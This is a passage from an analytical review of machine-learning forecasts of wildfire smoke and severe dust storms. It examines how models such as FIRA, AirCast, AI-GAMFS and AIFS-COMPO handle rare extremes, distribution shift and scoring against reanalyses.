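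The model also forecast fires where cloud or smoke had kept MODIS from detecting any. Di Giuseppe and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to fill gaps in emission estimates, arguing that the gaps in the training data are not systematic and so do not bias the model. That seems only partly true, because thick smoke causes some of the gaps, so they are probably most common over the largest fires. The researchers have not tested whether filling the gaps improves a smoke forecast.

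### Forecasting how fiercely they burn

Estimating smoke requires more than the probability of a fire, so FIRA, a model built by Hung and colleagues, also forecasts the fire's heat. One network predicts which cells in a 15 km square around an existing fire will be burning an hour later, and a set of decision trees predicts how much heat each burning cell will give off. FIRA feeds each hour's predictions back in as the next input to forecast up to 24 hours ahead. The team used fires from 2020 and kept August for testing.

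FIRA located fires fairly well but underestimated the strong ones. Agricultural and grassland fires outnumbered wildfires two to one in the training data, and in the August test they averaged 29 MW, compared with 331 MW for wildfires. The model's forecasts were slightly too high for agricultural and grassland fires and too low for wildfires. One hour ahead, its wildfire forecasts were only 14 MW too low on average. In a 24-hour forecast of the California fires of 20 August, the shortfall was about 200 MW, and after 12 hours the forecasts explained almost none of the differences in heat between cells.

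The Park Fire, which burned in California in July 2024, was a harder test. It averaged about 1,070 MW on the day of the forecast, compared with about 180 MW for fires in the training data, and FIRA's forecasts were far too low. The fire also spread beyond the 15 km square that the model assumes will contain it.

To see how this affects smoke, Hung and colleagues ran a NOAA smoke model for 7–10 September 2020 with four versions of the fire data. The table shows the average smoke over the area.

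| Fire data used | Ground-level smoke (micrograms per cubic metre) | Aerosol optical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data for the day itself | 66.2 | 0.34 |
| Satellite data for the day before, as in current forecasts | 94.7 | 0.42 |
| FIRA's forecast | 46.0 | 0.13 |
| FIRA's forecast, doubled | 67.3 | 0.30 |

The persistence run had too much smoke because the fires weakened during the period. With FIRA's unadjusted forecast, the optical depth of the whole column fell by 62% while smoke at ground level fell by only 30%, as one would expect if weaker fires also release their smoke lower down. Doubling the heat in FIRA's forecast brought both values close to those in the run that used same-day satellite data.

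The close match is less impressive than it looks. Hung and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example of a possible treatment, and nothing suggests that it would suit another fire. Part of the shortfall comes from new fires, which FIRA leaves out by design, so doubling the old fires makes up for the missing ones but in the wrong places. The model had also trained on roughly half the usable samples from those same September days, because the team drew its training samples at random from every month except August. Its weather inputs were analyses rather than forecasts, an advantage that a real forecast wouldn't have. The best row of the table is also a simulation rather than a measurement.

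A third group, from NOAA and several universities, wants to forecast emissions up to 45 days ahead. The group's system learns from four years of data and seven global emission inventories, which often disagree, according to CIRES's *Artificial intelligence takes on wildfire emissions* (2026). It forecasts radiative power and converts it into emissions. The team has made real-time seven-day forecasts since October 2025 and calls them promising. In longer-range tests on an average fire season and an extreme one, the system had limited skill in simulating large wildfires. Four years is a short record for such fires, but the researchers do not say whether that explains the limited skill.

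### An alarm threshold from a quiet year

Anyone who turns fire probabilities into warnings needs a threshold, and can only choose it from past years, which may differ greatly from the year being forecast. *CanadaFireSat* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting which 100-metre squares in Canada will burn in the next eight days, illustrates the risk. The team trained its models on 2016–2021, tuned them on 2022 and tested them on 2023. Fires burned 1.38 million hectares in 2022 and 14.01 million in 2023.

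The simplest forecaster in the benchmark uses the Canadian Fire Weather Index, which rates fire danger from temperature, humidity, wind and rain. It predicts fire wherever the index exceeds 6, the threshold that worked best in 2022. Burned squares made up 11.5% of the 2022 sample and 19.6% of the 2023 sample, although the weather at the unburned locations was similar in the two years.

A small calculation shows what this does to a threshold. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right for 2022, and the only change in 2023 is that fires are more common, which is a label shift. The odds of fire then rise for every square by a factor of

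(0.196 / 0.804) / (0.115 / 0.885) ≈ 1.9

A square with a predicted fire chance of 19% now has a true chance of about 30%. A service that wants to act when the true chance reaches 30%, but keeps its threshold at a predicted 30%, will ignore every square predicted between 19% and 30%. The change was much larger in the real landscape than in the sample, because the team picked about two unburned locations for each burned one in every season. Porta and colleagues also plotted F1 against the probability threshold, and the curves for 2022 and 2023 differ, which they take as evidence of distribution shift.

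The headline scores hide this problem. The best model's F1 rose from 0.51 in 2022 to 0.60 in 2023, and the fire index's rose from 0.33 to 0.50, but part of the rise comes from fires being more common in 2023. Predicting fire everywhere would score 0.21 in 2022 and 0.33 in 2023.

Porta and colleagues therefore made a harder test for 2023, in which the unburned locations matched the burned ones in fire weather, land cover and month. The best F1 fell to 0.37, only a little above the fire index's 0.33. The main remaining difference between the burned and unburned locations is ignition, but adding lightning, roads and population to the inputs hardly helped.

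### Trained on one drought, tested on others

Drought affects how much smoke a fire makes as well as how far it spreads. Morrow, Crockett and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated fires in the Upper Rio Grande Watershed in *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators*. They were building an emulator, a learned model that reproduces the output of a physics-based model with much less computation. Each of their 7,339 simulated snapshots took about 11 minutes on 20 processor cores, whereas the emulator needs less than a millisecond.

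Its input is a map of how long ago each place caught fire, and its output is a map of the smoke in the air above. The researchers compress each map into a list of weights on recurring patterns, 686 for fire and 273 for smoke. In the simplest version, they then fit a single matrix *M* such that

*b* = *Ma*

where *a* is the list of fire weights and *b* the list of smoke weights. Fitting *M* takes 0.02 seconds.

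When Morrow and colleagues trained the emulator on low, medium and high drought, its smoke area on new fires had a median threat score of 0.61 (they call the measure intersection over union). When they trained it on medium drought alone, the score fell to about 0.3 for both low and high drought. The chance that the emulator ranks a random smoky point above a random clear one fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for low drought. Guessing would give 0.5, and the researchers call the resulting classifier essentially uninformative.

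They suspect fuel moisture, which they had set at 10%, 5% and 0% for low, medium and high drought. Drier fuel gives off proportionally more smoke, but the emulator has no moisture input. Two fires with the same burn map can therefore produce different amounts of smoke, which makes this a concept shift. The experiment doesn't settle the cause, because the medium-drought training set was also smaller and the team did not train a control on an equally small mixture of all three droughts, as the cyclone researchers did when they deleted strong storms. The problem is easy to fix for the emulator's intended use, since Morrow and colleagues choose the scenarios in advance and can simulate all of them. A forecaster facing a drought worse than any on record would first have to simulate one that severe.

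### Whether to go out, and when

Most people use a smoke forecast to decide whether to stay indoors today and, if not, when to go out. Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?*, scored six forecasts on those two decisions for 30 US urban areas from May to October 2023. Four were physics-based: HRRR-Smoke, NASA's GEOS-CF, the European CAMS forecast and NOAA's National Air Quality Forecast Capability (NAQFC). The other two were HAQES, which averages five physics-based forecasts, and Aurora, Microsoft's learned model. The baseline was a persistence forecast that started from the local monitor's morning reading.

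For the first decision, a day counted as high if PM2.5 exceeded 35 in any hour. Of 5,031 city-days, 219 were high. For the second, the team asked what would happen to someone who went out in the hour with the lowest forecast. The excess exposure for that day is

*P*(*k*) − *P*(*m*)

where *P* is the measured PM2.5, *k* the hour with the lowest forecast and *m* the hour that was really cleanest. Persistence forecasts the same value for every hour, so its score is that of a person who goes out at random. The F1 values below follow from the published counts.

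| | High days caught (of 219) | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Mean excess exposure on high days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 69 | 7 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 19.3 |
| HRRR-Smoke | 27 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 12.3 |
| GEOS-CF | 169 | 1,892 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10.8 |
| CAMS | 79 | 41 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 10.5 |
| NAQFC | 64 | 130 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 10.8 |
| HAQES | 71 | 59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 17.5 |
| Aurora | 25 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 18.4 |

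No forecast was clearly better than the morning reading at identifying high-pollution days. GEOS-CF caught the most, but only about one in twelve of its warnings was correct. Aurora and HRRR-Smoke missed almost nine in ten high-pollution days, although both classified 96% of all days correctly. The researchers point out in *Evaluating hourly air pollution forecasts in a time of more frequent wildfires*, an interview by Dwortzan (2026), that average scores hide such failures.

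Individual episodes show the same thing. Smoke kept San Francisco's PM2.5 around 35 or higher for several days in September 2023, with a peak near 100. None of the six forecasts went above 35, although monitors were already detecting the smoke and officials had issued alerts. In Philadelphia that June, when readings passed 300, HRRR-Smoke forecast high levels on the two worst days but underestimated how high they would go and how long they would last. Someone relying on it might have gone out in the evening into much worse air than expected.

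The forecasts were more useful for choosing an hour. On high days, CAMS, GEOS-CF and NAQFC cut excess exposure by almost half compared with persistence, and HRRR-Smoke cut it by about a third even though it caught so few of those days. This score depends only on how a forecast ranks the hours, so one that is five times too low all day would still score perfectly if its peaks and lulls came at the right times. Aurora hardly beat a random choice, which is unsurprising because it forecasts PM2.5 only every 12 hours. It also learned to forecast air quality from CAMS data rather than from monitors, and its only information about fires comes through CAMS.

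The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasts. The team averaged them over a radius of at least 50 km, while the measurements mostly came from monitors within 10 km of a city's centre, and persistence started from those same monitors. NOAA has since replaced the version of NAQFC that the team tested. The 219 high city-days came from a single season and, as in the California benchmark, from far fewer smoke episodes. But the gap between the two decisions is large, and a simple change might improve the forecasts: using the morning reading to set the level and the physics-based forecast to set the timing. Berlinghieri and colleagues did not test this.

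## Severe dust storms: learning from many places and from a physical model

Dust is the easiest of the three hazards to learn from weather data, but any one place has few severe storms on record, and recent storms have been far more severe than those. Researchers have compensated by training networks on a whole region at once, leaving part of the calculation to a physics-based dust model, or weighting errors on rare days more heavily in training.

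### Storms beyond the record

El Paso had more than six hours of continuous dust storm on 18 March 2025, when its hourly PM10 reached a record 8,142 micrograms per cubic metre. PM10 averaged 2,064 for the day, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. Six hours at the peak value and clean air for the rest of the day would give the same average, so the peak can't have been a brief spike. Schools, highways and airports closed, and several highway crashes were fatal. A month later, dust from Mongolia pushed hourly PM10 above 1,000 across parts of northern China and to between 3,000 and 4,000 in some areas. An (2026), in *Developments in Monitoring and Multi-Model Applications of Dust Weather*, lists extreme East Asian storms in 2021, 2023 and 2025 and reports that such storms have again become more frequent and intense since the mid-2010s.

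Forecasters should expect records like these to be broken. If years are independent and the climate is steady, the chance that the worst storm of the next *m* years exceeds the worst of the past *n* is *m*/(*n* + *m*). For a place with 27 years of data, that is 1 in 28 for the coming year and 27% for the coming decade. A service that covers ten such places, far enough apart to have separate storms, has a 96% chance of seeing at least one record broken within ten years. The odds are higher where storms are getting worse.

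One place offers few dust storms to train on. Researchers in Israel had about 60,000 short sequences of weather maps, each with some 60 variables, or roughly one sequence every three hours for about two decades. Even so, it was rare for several storms to form in the same location, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Dust in the Wind* (2023). *Six types of dust events in Eastern Mediterranean*, by Nissenbaum, Sarafian and colleagues, sorts the storms into six types, so a network has fewer examples of each type than the total suggests.

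### Giving the network a second task

A network with far more adjustable numbers than storms to learn from can overfit, meaning that it reproduces every storm in its training data without learning anything general. If the air over Turkey happened to be unusually moist before all eight storms at Beersheba, in southern Israel, the network may come to treat moist Turkish air as a sign of dust and then fail on the ninth storm.

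Multi-task learning reduces the risk by training one network on several related tasks at once. The tasks share most of the network's layers, and each has its own small branch at the end. With one extra task, the loss becomes

*L* = *L*(main) + λ*L*(extra)

where λ sets how much the extra task counts. Training adjusts the shared layers to reduce the sum. A rule that fits Beersheba by coincidence will usually be wrong for the extra task, so it raises *L*(extra) and training tends to discard it.

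In 2023, Ron Sarafian, Dori Nissenbaum and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute applied this to dust. They trained a network mainly to forecast whether a storm would reach a given place, with the extra task of following the dust over a much larger area. A network meant for Beersheba, for example, also had to learn how badly the same storm affected Lebanon.

The extra task supplies many more values to learn from, but not all of them add new information. When a storm hit Beersheba, the values at neighbouring points largely repeat what the Beersheba value shows, because the same dust cloud covered them. Storms that crossed Lebanon and missed Beersheba are new examples, and most of the benefit probably comes from them. Neither source contains a storm worse than the worst recorded in the region.

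In winter and spring, when Israel gets most of its dust, the network forecast more than 80% of storms 24 hours ahead and around 70% two days ahead. Most of the storms it missed developed quickly in a small area, where a regional view gives little advance warning. These percentages measure only recall, and the Institute does not report the number of false alarms. It credits the extra task with the improvement but does not give the same network's score without that task, so the size of the gain is unclear.

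The extra task can also come from a physics-based model. *Dense Forecasting of Wildfire Smoke Particulate Matter* (2020) is an early example from smoke forecasting, where ground monitors are sparse. The network's main task was to predict PM2.5, with the loss computed only at grid points that had a measurement. Two other branches were trained to reproduce the complete maps from two Canadian smoke forecasts, FireWork and BlueSky Canada. These maps gave the network a target at every grid point, but it also learned any errors they contained.

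### Correcting the maps

Sarafian has suggested that the Israeli network could forecast dust elsewhere with a few adjustments. The group's next published test, in the Balkans, used a newly trained network and dealt with a different weakness, the quality of the dust maps.

*Correction of CAMS PM10 Reanalysis Improves AI-Based Dust Event Forecast* (2025) compares the CAMS reanalysis with ground stations in Turkey and the Balkans. Average PM10 was 48 micrograms per cubic metre at the stations and 22 in the reanalysis, with standard deviations of 53 and 15.5. A network trained on the reanalysis learns from storms that look weaker than they do at the stations. Some of the gap comes from scale rather than error, because a station may stand beside a busy road, while a reanalysis value is an average over a cell about 80 km across.

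The team built the correction in three steps:

1. At 237 stations in Turkey, they calculated the error of the reanalysis every three hours from 2013 to 2020.
2. They trained decision trees to predict that error from wind, humidity, vegetation, aerosol optical depth and the time of year. Coordinates were not among the inputs, so the trees could not simply memorise places.
3. They subtracted the predicted error from the maps, including those for regions without any of the Turkish stations.

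At 38 Balkan stations, the correction cut the average error from 26.3 to 14.6 micrograms. A simpler correction that used only location and date reduced it to 19.5, so the weather and satellite inputs helped. But the Balkan test covered the same years as the Turkish training data. Saharan dust that crosses Greece and goes on to western Turkey would appear in both, so the test is better evidence that the correction works in new places than that it works for new storms.

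The team then trained the same forecasting network twice, once on the original maps and once on the corrected ones, which covered the Sahara, the Mediterranean and southern Europe. They used 2013–2018 for training and 2019–2020 for testing. With the corrected maps, recall rose by about seven percentage points for forecasts up to a day ahead and by three points for forecasts one to three days ahead. F1 rose by about five points up to 48 hours ahead. At equal precision, recall 18 hours ahead was 11 points higher, which meant catching about 180 more hours of events a year.

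If 180 hours are 11% of the total, the test region has about 1,600 event hours a year, nearly a fifth of all hours. Events are this common because any three-hour period with PM10 above 50 micrograms counts as one, which includes 22% of all observations. The average event reached only 91 micrograms, while the El Paso peak was more than 160 times the threshold. About 44% of the events fell in the winter months, when smoke from heating can also push PM10 above 50, so part of the gain may not concern desert dust.

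The method would probably help less with a severe storm. The forecasting network sorts PM10 into ten levels, and the top level has no upper limit, so 200 and 2,000 micrograms would produce the same forecast. The correction is also needed most over the Sahara, where much of the dust starts, but the decision trees were trained on data from stations in Turkey. Decision trees give roughly constant answers beyond the range of their training data, so a storm far stronger than any at those stations would get a correction suited to a weaker one.

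### Keeping the physics at the source

A physics-based dust model splits the problem into emission, which is how much dust the wind lifts, and transport, which is where the dust goes. Severe storms are hard to extrapolate mainly because of emission. A widely used formula, from the GOCART aerosol model, gives the dust lifted from a patch of ground, for particles of one size, as

*F* = *CSu*²(*u* − *u*ₜ)

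when the wind speed *u* exceeds a threshold *u*ₜ, and zero otherwise. *S* describes how easily the soil erodes, and *C* is a constant. With a threshold of 6 metres per second, a wind of 10 gives 400 units of dust, a wind of 15 gives 2,025 and a wind of 20 gives 5,600. A learned rule whose training data stopped at 15, and which levelled off there, would forecast barely a third of the dust from a wind of 20. The formula carries on rising, though its constants are uncertain and real soils can run out of loose material.

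Transport is easier for a model to learn. In the same wind, doubling the dust at the source roughly doubles the dust downwind, because air carries thin and thick plumes in almost the same way. The exception is very thick dust, which alters the weather by blocking sunlight. A network can therefore learn transport from the many weak storms in a record and apply it to a strong one, provided its design preserves this proportionality.

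AI-DUST, a system that Wang and Hua published in *npj Clean Air* in 2025, uses a physics-based scheme for emission and a neural network trained on a numerical dust model for transport. It takes its winds from an AI weather forecast, and WMO describes using such forecasts in dust models as an emerging approach. The numerical model can produce as many simulated examples of transport as the developers' computing resources allow, so the observed record doesn't limit training for that part of the problem. The network can't become more realistic than the numerical model, though, because it also learns that model's errors in settling and rain.

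The wind forecast is the most likely weak point of any system built like this. Zhang and colleagues found that learned weather models underestimated record-breaking winds, so the system would underestimate a severe storm even with a perfect emission scheme. The emission formula also magnifies errors in the wind. If the true wind is 20 metres per second and the forecast is 18, the formula gives 3,888 units of dust instead of 5,600, so a 10% error in the wind removes 31% of the dust. The effect is larger close to the threshold, where forecasting a wind of 7 metres per second as 6.3 gives only a quarter of the dust.

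Machine learning can also correct the output of a physics-based simulation after it has run. Sha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving dust aerosol simulation over northern China*, used this approach for Shaanxi, a province downwind of the Gobi. They first improved the simulation's dust source term by using satellite data to update the map of erodible soil every month. They then corrected the simulated dust with a combination of three machine-learning models trained on the springs of 2018 to 2022.

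In spring 2023, the correction raised the simulation's correlation with measured PM10 by 50 to 52% and reduced its error, after removing the average bias, by 48 to 66%. The physics-based model had overestimated PM10 during dust episodes, whereas the reanalysis had underestimated it in the Balkans. The correction also cut the simulation's variability by 58 to 78%. For the result to match the real variability, the original simulation would have to vary 2.4 to 4.5 times as much as the measurements. That is possible for a model that overestimates PM10 in storms, but such a strong correction might also lower the forecast for a storm that the model had got right.

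The improvement was large in northern Shaanxi and limited in the south, where less of the PM10 is desert dust. Sha and colleagues warn against applying such corrections far from monitors. China's stations cluster in city centres and are sparse at the edges of the deserts, where storms begin. The test also covered only one spring.

### The price of weighting rare days

If developers can't find more severe storms, they can make errors on the ones they have count for more. This is a reweighted loss. Its effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which PM2.5 is 20 on 95% of days and 400 on the other 5%, and the inputs look identical on all of them. With squared error and a weight *w* on the rare days, the best forecast is

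(0.95 × 20 + *w* × 0.05 × 400) / (0.95 + *w* × 0.05)

This is 39 when *w* = 1, as before, and 119/1.2, or about 99, when *w* = 5. The increase in *w* reduces the shortfall on a day with 400 from 361 to 301, but raises the excess on an ordinary day from 19 to 79.

| Weight on rare days | Forecast | Average squared error, unweighted | Chance of 400 at which the forecast passes 225.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
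| 1 | 39 | 6,859 | 54% |
| 5 | 99 | 10,479 | 19% |
| 20 | 215 | 37,790 | 6% |

The last column assumes that some days carry a higher risk than others and that the model can identify them. Weighting the rare days fivefold then triggers an alarm at a 19% chance, which is about what an emergency planner might want. The unweighted model forecasts 92 at a 19% chance, so a service that uses it can get identical warnings by lowering its alarm level from 225.5 to 92, and its forecast of the average concentration stays unbiased.

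The weighted model behaves as if the rare days made up 21% of the record instead of 5%, which is a deliberate label shift. Weighting may also help a network of limited size learn the details of storms better, because they dominate its loss. An experiment would have to separate that benefit from the upward shift.

Nedungadi, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *AirCast*, tested a weighted loss for the Middle East and North Africa. The project involved the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, as well as Sarafian and another of the Weizmann researchers. They sorted the training values into narrow bands of concentration and gave each value the weight

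*W* = (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ)

where *n* is the number of training values in its band and β = 0.8 worked best. A value that is alone in its band has a weight of 1, and a very common value has a weight of 0.2, so the largest possible advantage is fivefold. It disappears quickly. A band with ten values already has a weight of 0.22. MBZUAI's *The AI model improving air pollution prediction* describes the loss as penalising errors on high-pollution days far more than on clean ones, but by this formula the emphasis falls almost entirely on a few extreme values. A band with no training values gets a weight of zero, so the loss can do nothing for a storm beyond the record.

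AirCast also uses absolute error, for which the best forecast is a weighted median. In the example, that forecast stays at 20 until the weight on the rare days passes 19, then jumps to 400, so a fivefold weight would leave it at 20. Real concentrations are spread out, so the median would climb more gradually, but weights for squared error and absolute error are still not interchangeable.

The weighted loss cut AirCast's root mean square error by about 4%, from 10.05 to 9.63 for PM2.5 and from 15.34 to 14.78 for PM10. These gains are probably real, because repeated training runs of the final model differed by only around 0.1 for PM2.5 and 0.2 for PM10. But they may have little to do with storms. Unweighted absolute error pulls forecasts towards the median, which is too low to minimise root mean square error when the data have a long upper tail. Any small upward shift in the forecasts would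 then reduce the error on average.

Nedungadi and colleagues mapped the forecast errors for two dust storms, in Saudi Arabia on 29 October 2017 and in Kuwait two days later, but did not score high-pollution days separately. They concluded that the model could detect such events but had room for improvement. Each grid cell was about 600 km wide, so a storm covered a few cells at most and its peak was averaged away before the model received the data. MBZUAI reports that the CAMS physics-based forecast was too low by up to 30 micrograms in the Saudi storm. Differences of that size are small compared with the thousands of micrograms measured in El Paso.

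Instead of using weighting, a model can draw several possible outcomes, so that it need not forecast their average. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025) introduces SynCast, which does this for the same region. SynCast's 24-hour root mean square error for PM2.5 was about 18 to 39% lower than those of AirCast and Microsoft's Aurora. For the storm that carried dust from Iraq and Syria to the Gulf in late May 2022, SynCast reproduced the plume's extent and strength better than Aurora or a version of SynCast without sampling did. This is one storm, but it was among the region's most severe multi-day outbreaks in recent decades, so it is a more relevant test than an average over two years.

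### What China's trial has published

Since late November 2025, the Lanzhou Institute of Arid Meteorology has been testing AI dust forecasts in Gansu, in north-west China. It uses AI-GAMFS, a machine-learning model that predicts weather and aerosols together for the whole globe. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Novel system tracks sandstorms precisely*, report that the institute's system refines forecasts from a 50 km grid to 5 km, produces a five-day global forecast in under a minute and updates eight times a day.

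Hu and Ma describe one event from the start of the trial, when dust spread from Xinjiang across several northern provinces around 22 November. The system gave warning signals two to three days ahead, and an update early on the 22nd closely matched observations. However, the ground reports were of floating dust and blowing sand, which Chinese stations class as milder than a dust storm. The event shows that the system can follow dust over long distances, but it gives little evidence of how the system would handle a severe storm. Yue Ping, a researcher at the institute, said that the weaker events of summer and autumn, which mostly arrive from far away, are still difficult to forecast.

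By June 2026 the system had operated through a spring, and Duan Haixia, a chief expert at the institute, told Xinhua that it had accurately predicted more than ten major dust events across northern China since late 2025. Xinhua's *AI empowers China's sandstorm forecasting with speed and precision* (2026) reports that the National Meteorological Center and more than ten provincial departments now use the model. An reports case studies in which the Chinese AI system forecast long-range dust transport better than several regional numerical models.

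The claim of ten successes leaves out the misses and false alarms. Recall was above 90% if there were 11 major events, but about half if there were 20. These accounts also leave out the peak concentrations that the system forecast, which matter for a severe storm. A forecast of 500 micrograms on a day that reaches 4,000 gets the date right, but a road authority relying on it might well leave the highway open.

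## Global models of dust and smoke trained on reanalysis

The forecasts being tested in Gansu come from AI-GAMFS, one of several machine-learning models that predict aerosols for the whole globe. A global model can learn from examples in other regions, since a dust storm that would be unprecedented in Shaanxi may resemble dozens in the Sahara. But developers train global models on reanalyses, so the models also learn the reanalyses' errors.

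### AI-GAMFS against physics-based dust models

*Advancing global aerosol forecasting with artificial intelligence* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AI-GAMFS, a model trained on 42 years (1980 to 2021) of MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis of weather and aerosols. The training data contain about 120,000 states, three hours apart, on a grid of roughly 50 km. Each state has 42 weather variables and 12 aerosol variables, including the optical depth and surface concentration of dust, sulphate, black carbon, organic carbon and sea salt.

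The team trained four networks, which forecast 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours ahead, and chained them to reach longer lead times in fewer steps. A 45-hour forecast takes three 12-hour steps and one 9-hour step instead of fifteen 3-hour steps. For forecasts five days ahead, combining the networks typically cut the root mean square error by 15% compared with using the 3-hour network alone.

Gui and colleagues then compared the system's 2023 forecasts for East Asia with those of five physics-based models, using MERRA-2 as the truth. These are the results for forecasts three days ahead.

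| Physics-based model | AI-GAMFS's gain in correlation (dust optical depth) | AI-GAMFS's reduction in root mean square error (surface dust) |
|---|---|---|
| SILAM (Finland) | 12% | 39% |
| CAMS (ECMWF) | 18% | no surface dust forecast |
| MASINGAR (Japan) | 34% | 75% |
| CUACE/Dust (China) | 107% | 70% |
| ADAM (South Korea) | 202% | 47% |

Smoothing explains some of the difference in error, because a smooth forecast avoids the double penalty. But by the double-penalty formula, smoothing lowers the root mean square error by at most 29% if both forecasts correlate equally well with the truth and the rougher one has realistic variability. Smoothing alone therefore can't explain reductions of 39 to 75%. Either AI-GAMFS predicts the location of dust much more accurately, or the physics-based models produce far more dust than MERRA-2 contains. In the second case, comparing the forecasts with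 MERRA-2 can't show whether those models had too much dust or MERRA-2 had too little.

The same doubt applies to the team's case study of a very large dust storm that crossed northern China on 9–13 March 2023. (The map caption gives the year as 2024, but the physics-based forecasts the team collected cover only 2023.) Gui and colleagues report that AI-GAMFS reproduced the affected areas and the intensity, and forecast the increase in dust from the Gobi up to five days ahead. However, the intensity it matched was MERRA-2's, and the case study doesn't compare the forecasts with station readings.

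The preprint also compares AI-GAMFS with GEOS-FP, NASA's operational physics-based forecasting system. AI-GAMFS scored better on nearly all 12 aerosol variables, again with MERRA-2 as the truth. But the test covered only July and August 2024, because NASA keeps old forecasts for just two weeks, so it missed the East Asian dust season, which peaks in spring. AI-GAMFS was also less accurate than GEOS-FP on wind speed, which suggests it may do worse on severe storms, because dust emission rises steeply with wind.

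*Advancing operational global aerosol forecasting with machine learning* (2026), the version published in *Nature* in March 2026, makes more modest claims than the preprint. The preprint reported that AI-GAMFS forecast dust better than GEOS-FP, while the published abstract describes their dust forecasts as comparable. The paper still reports a lower error than GEOS-FP for total optical depth worldwide, and better forecasts of surface aerosols over the United States and China. The team now relies on independent ground observations to compare AI-GAMFS with CAMS and the regional dust models, and says that these suggest an improvement.

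### Scoring a model on its own training source

Let *a* be the error of a forecast and *b* the error of the reanalysis, both measured from the real concentration. The expected squared error of the forecast when scored against the reanalysis is

E[(*a* − *b*)²] = E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*]

If the two errors are unrelated, the last term is zero and the reanalysis's error adds to the forecast's. If a model has learned the reanalysis's errors, the last term is large and cancels much of the rest. Suppose two forecasts each have a real error of 10 micrograms and the reanalysis has an error of 8. Measured against the reanalysis, a forecast with unrelated errors has an error of 12.8, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the reanalysis's has an error of 6, although the two forecasts are equally good.

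In the AI-GAMFS preprint, the model predicted total optical depth better than CAMS throughout the five days when both were compared with MERRA-2. Gui and colleagues repeated the comparison with measurements from 297 stations of AERONET, a worldwide network of instruments that measure how much the air dims the sun. AI-GAMFS had the lower error at 34 of the 40 forecast steps and the higher correlation at 27, so its lead was partly real. But these instruments measure all aerosols in the column together, and only when the sun is visible, so they provide little evidence about dust at ground level in a severe storm.

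*Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale* (Kheder, Boy and Liu, 2026) describes Foehn, a model trained on daily maps of PM2.5 that other researchers had estimated from satellites, reanalyses and stations. Scored against those maps, Foehn detected each place's worst 1% of days four days ahead as well as CAMS did one day ahead. Scored against station readings, using each station's own worst 1% of days, this advantage did not last beyond the first day. In India, where the maps are on average 5.9 micrograms per cubic metre too low, Foehn's forecasts were 10.9 too low.

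A good score against a reanalysis shows that a network has learned how dust and smoke move in the reanalysis, which is most of what is needed to forecast arrival times. The score is much weaker evidence that the network can predict peak concentrations, because the CAMS reanalysis had less than half the PM10 that stations measured in Turkey and the Balkans.

### AIFS-COMPO in 2024

Harder and colleagues compared AIFS-COMPO with IFS-COMPO, the physics-based system behind the CAMS forecasts, on 2024, the year after AIFS-COMPO's training data end. They scored the forecasts mainly against observations. AIFS-COMPO had lower error, less bias and higher correlation for optical depth at the AERONET stations. For PM2.5 and PM10 in North America, Europe and China, it had lower error in four of the six combinations, most clearly in China, and about the same error for PM2.5 in Europe and PM10 in North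 America.

AIFS-COMPO did less well against the CAMS analysis, from which both systems start. It was ahead on total optical depth after the first day, and on sulphate and sea salt too. It trailed on dust until about day three. It trailed throughout the five days on organic matter, much of which comes from fires, though the gap narrowed. It was also slightly worse on PM10 throughout.

Part of this is because IFS-COMPO helps to produce the CAMS analysis, which gives it the same kind of advantage that HRES had when compared with its own analysis. That advantage should apply to every aerosol, so it doesn't explain why dust and organic matter lag for longer than sulphate and sea salt. A more likely reason is that dust and smoke come from sources that switch on and off.

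The analysis is also an unreliable reference for individual aerosol types. ECMWF's *State of suspense* (2026) explains that satellites measure total optical depth and that few observations exist for each type, so the system has to make assumptions about how to divide the total. A forecast of dust optical depth may therefore score worse because it divides the total differently from IFS-COMPO.

In October 2026, ECMWF began publishing experimental AIFS-COMPO charts for up to ten days ahead, twice the range of the CAMS forecasts (ECMWF, 2026). Laurence Rouil, the director of CAMS, said the physics-based system remains the benchmark for accuracy and reliability.

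### From reanalysis to operational data

Harder and colleagues also measured a distribution shift, which developers rarely do, by scoring AIFS-COMPO after each of its three rounds of training.

| Training so far | Steps ahead in training | Forecasts scored against observations |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, 2003–2023 | 1 | PM10 error clearly higher from 6 hours; correlation near zero by day 2 for PM10 and by day 5 for optical depth |
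| Plus operational data, 2019–2023 | 1 | Error much more stable, but still worse than IFS-COMPO |
| Plus longer rollouts on the same operational data | 1 to 24 | Best of the three versions, and better overall than IFS-COMPO |

A correlation near zero means that the forecast's rises and falls did not track those measured at the stations. Even forecasting the average for the time of year would usually do better.

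This failure could happen without an extreme event, because the reanalysis comes from one fixed version of the CAMS system, while the operational analyses come from newer versions that run on a finer grid. A network trained only on the reanalysis therefore starts a real forecast from a state slightly different from those it was trained on. Each three-hour step starts from the error in the previous one, so the forecast moves further from the training data over the 16 steps of a two-day forecast. The change in inputs is a covariate shift. There is probably a concept shift as well, because a newer version of the physics-based model may produce a different amount of dust from the same wind.

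The middle row of the table separates the effect of the operational data from that of the longer rollouts. The network learned to forecast only one step ahead in both of the first two training rounds, so the improvement between them must come from the operational data or the 60,000 extra training cycles. The extra cycles seem unlikely to matter so much after the first 250,000. AIFS-COMPO overtook the physics-based system only after training on the longer rollouts.

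Neither repair adds severe storms to the training data. The five years of operational data contain fewer of them than the 21 years of reanalysis. Fine-tuning corrected a mismatch between the reanalysis and the operational data, but a record-breaking dust storm would still fall outside the range of the training data.

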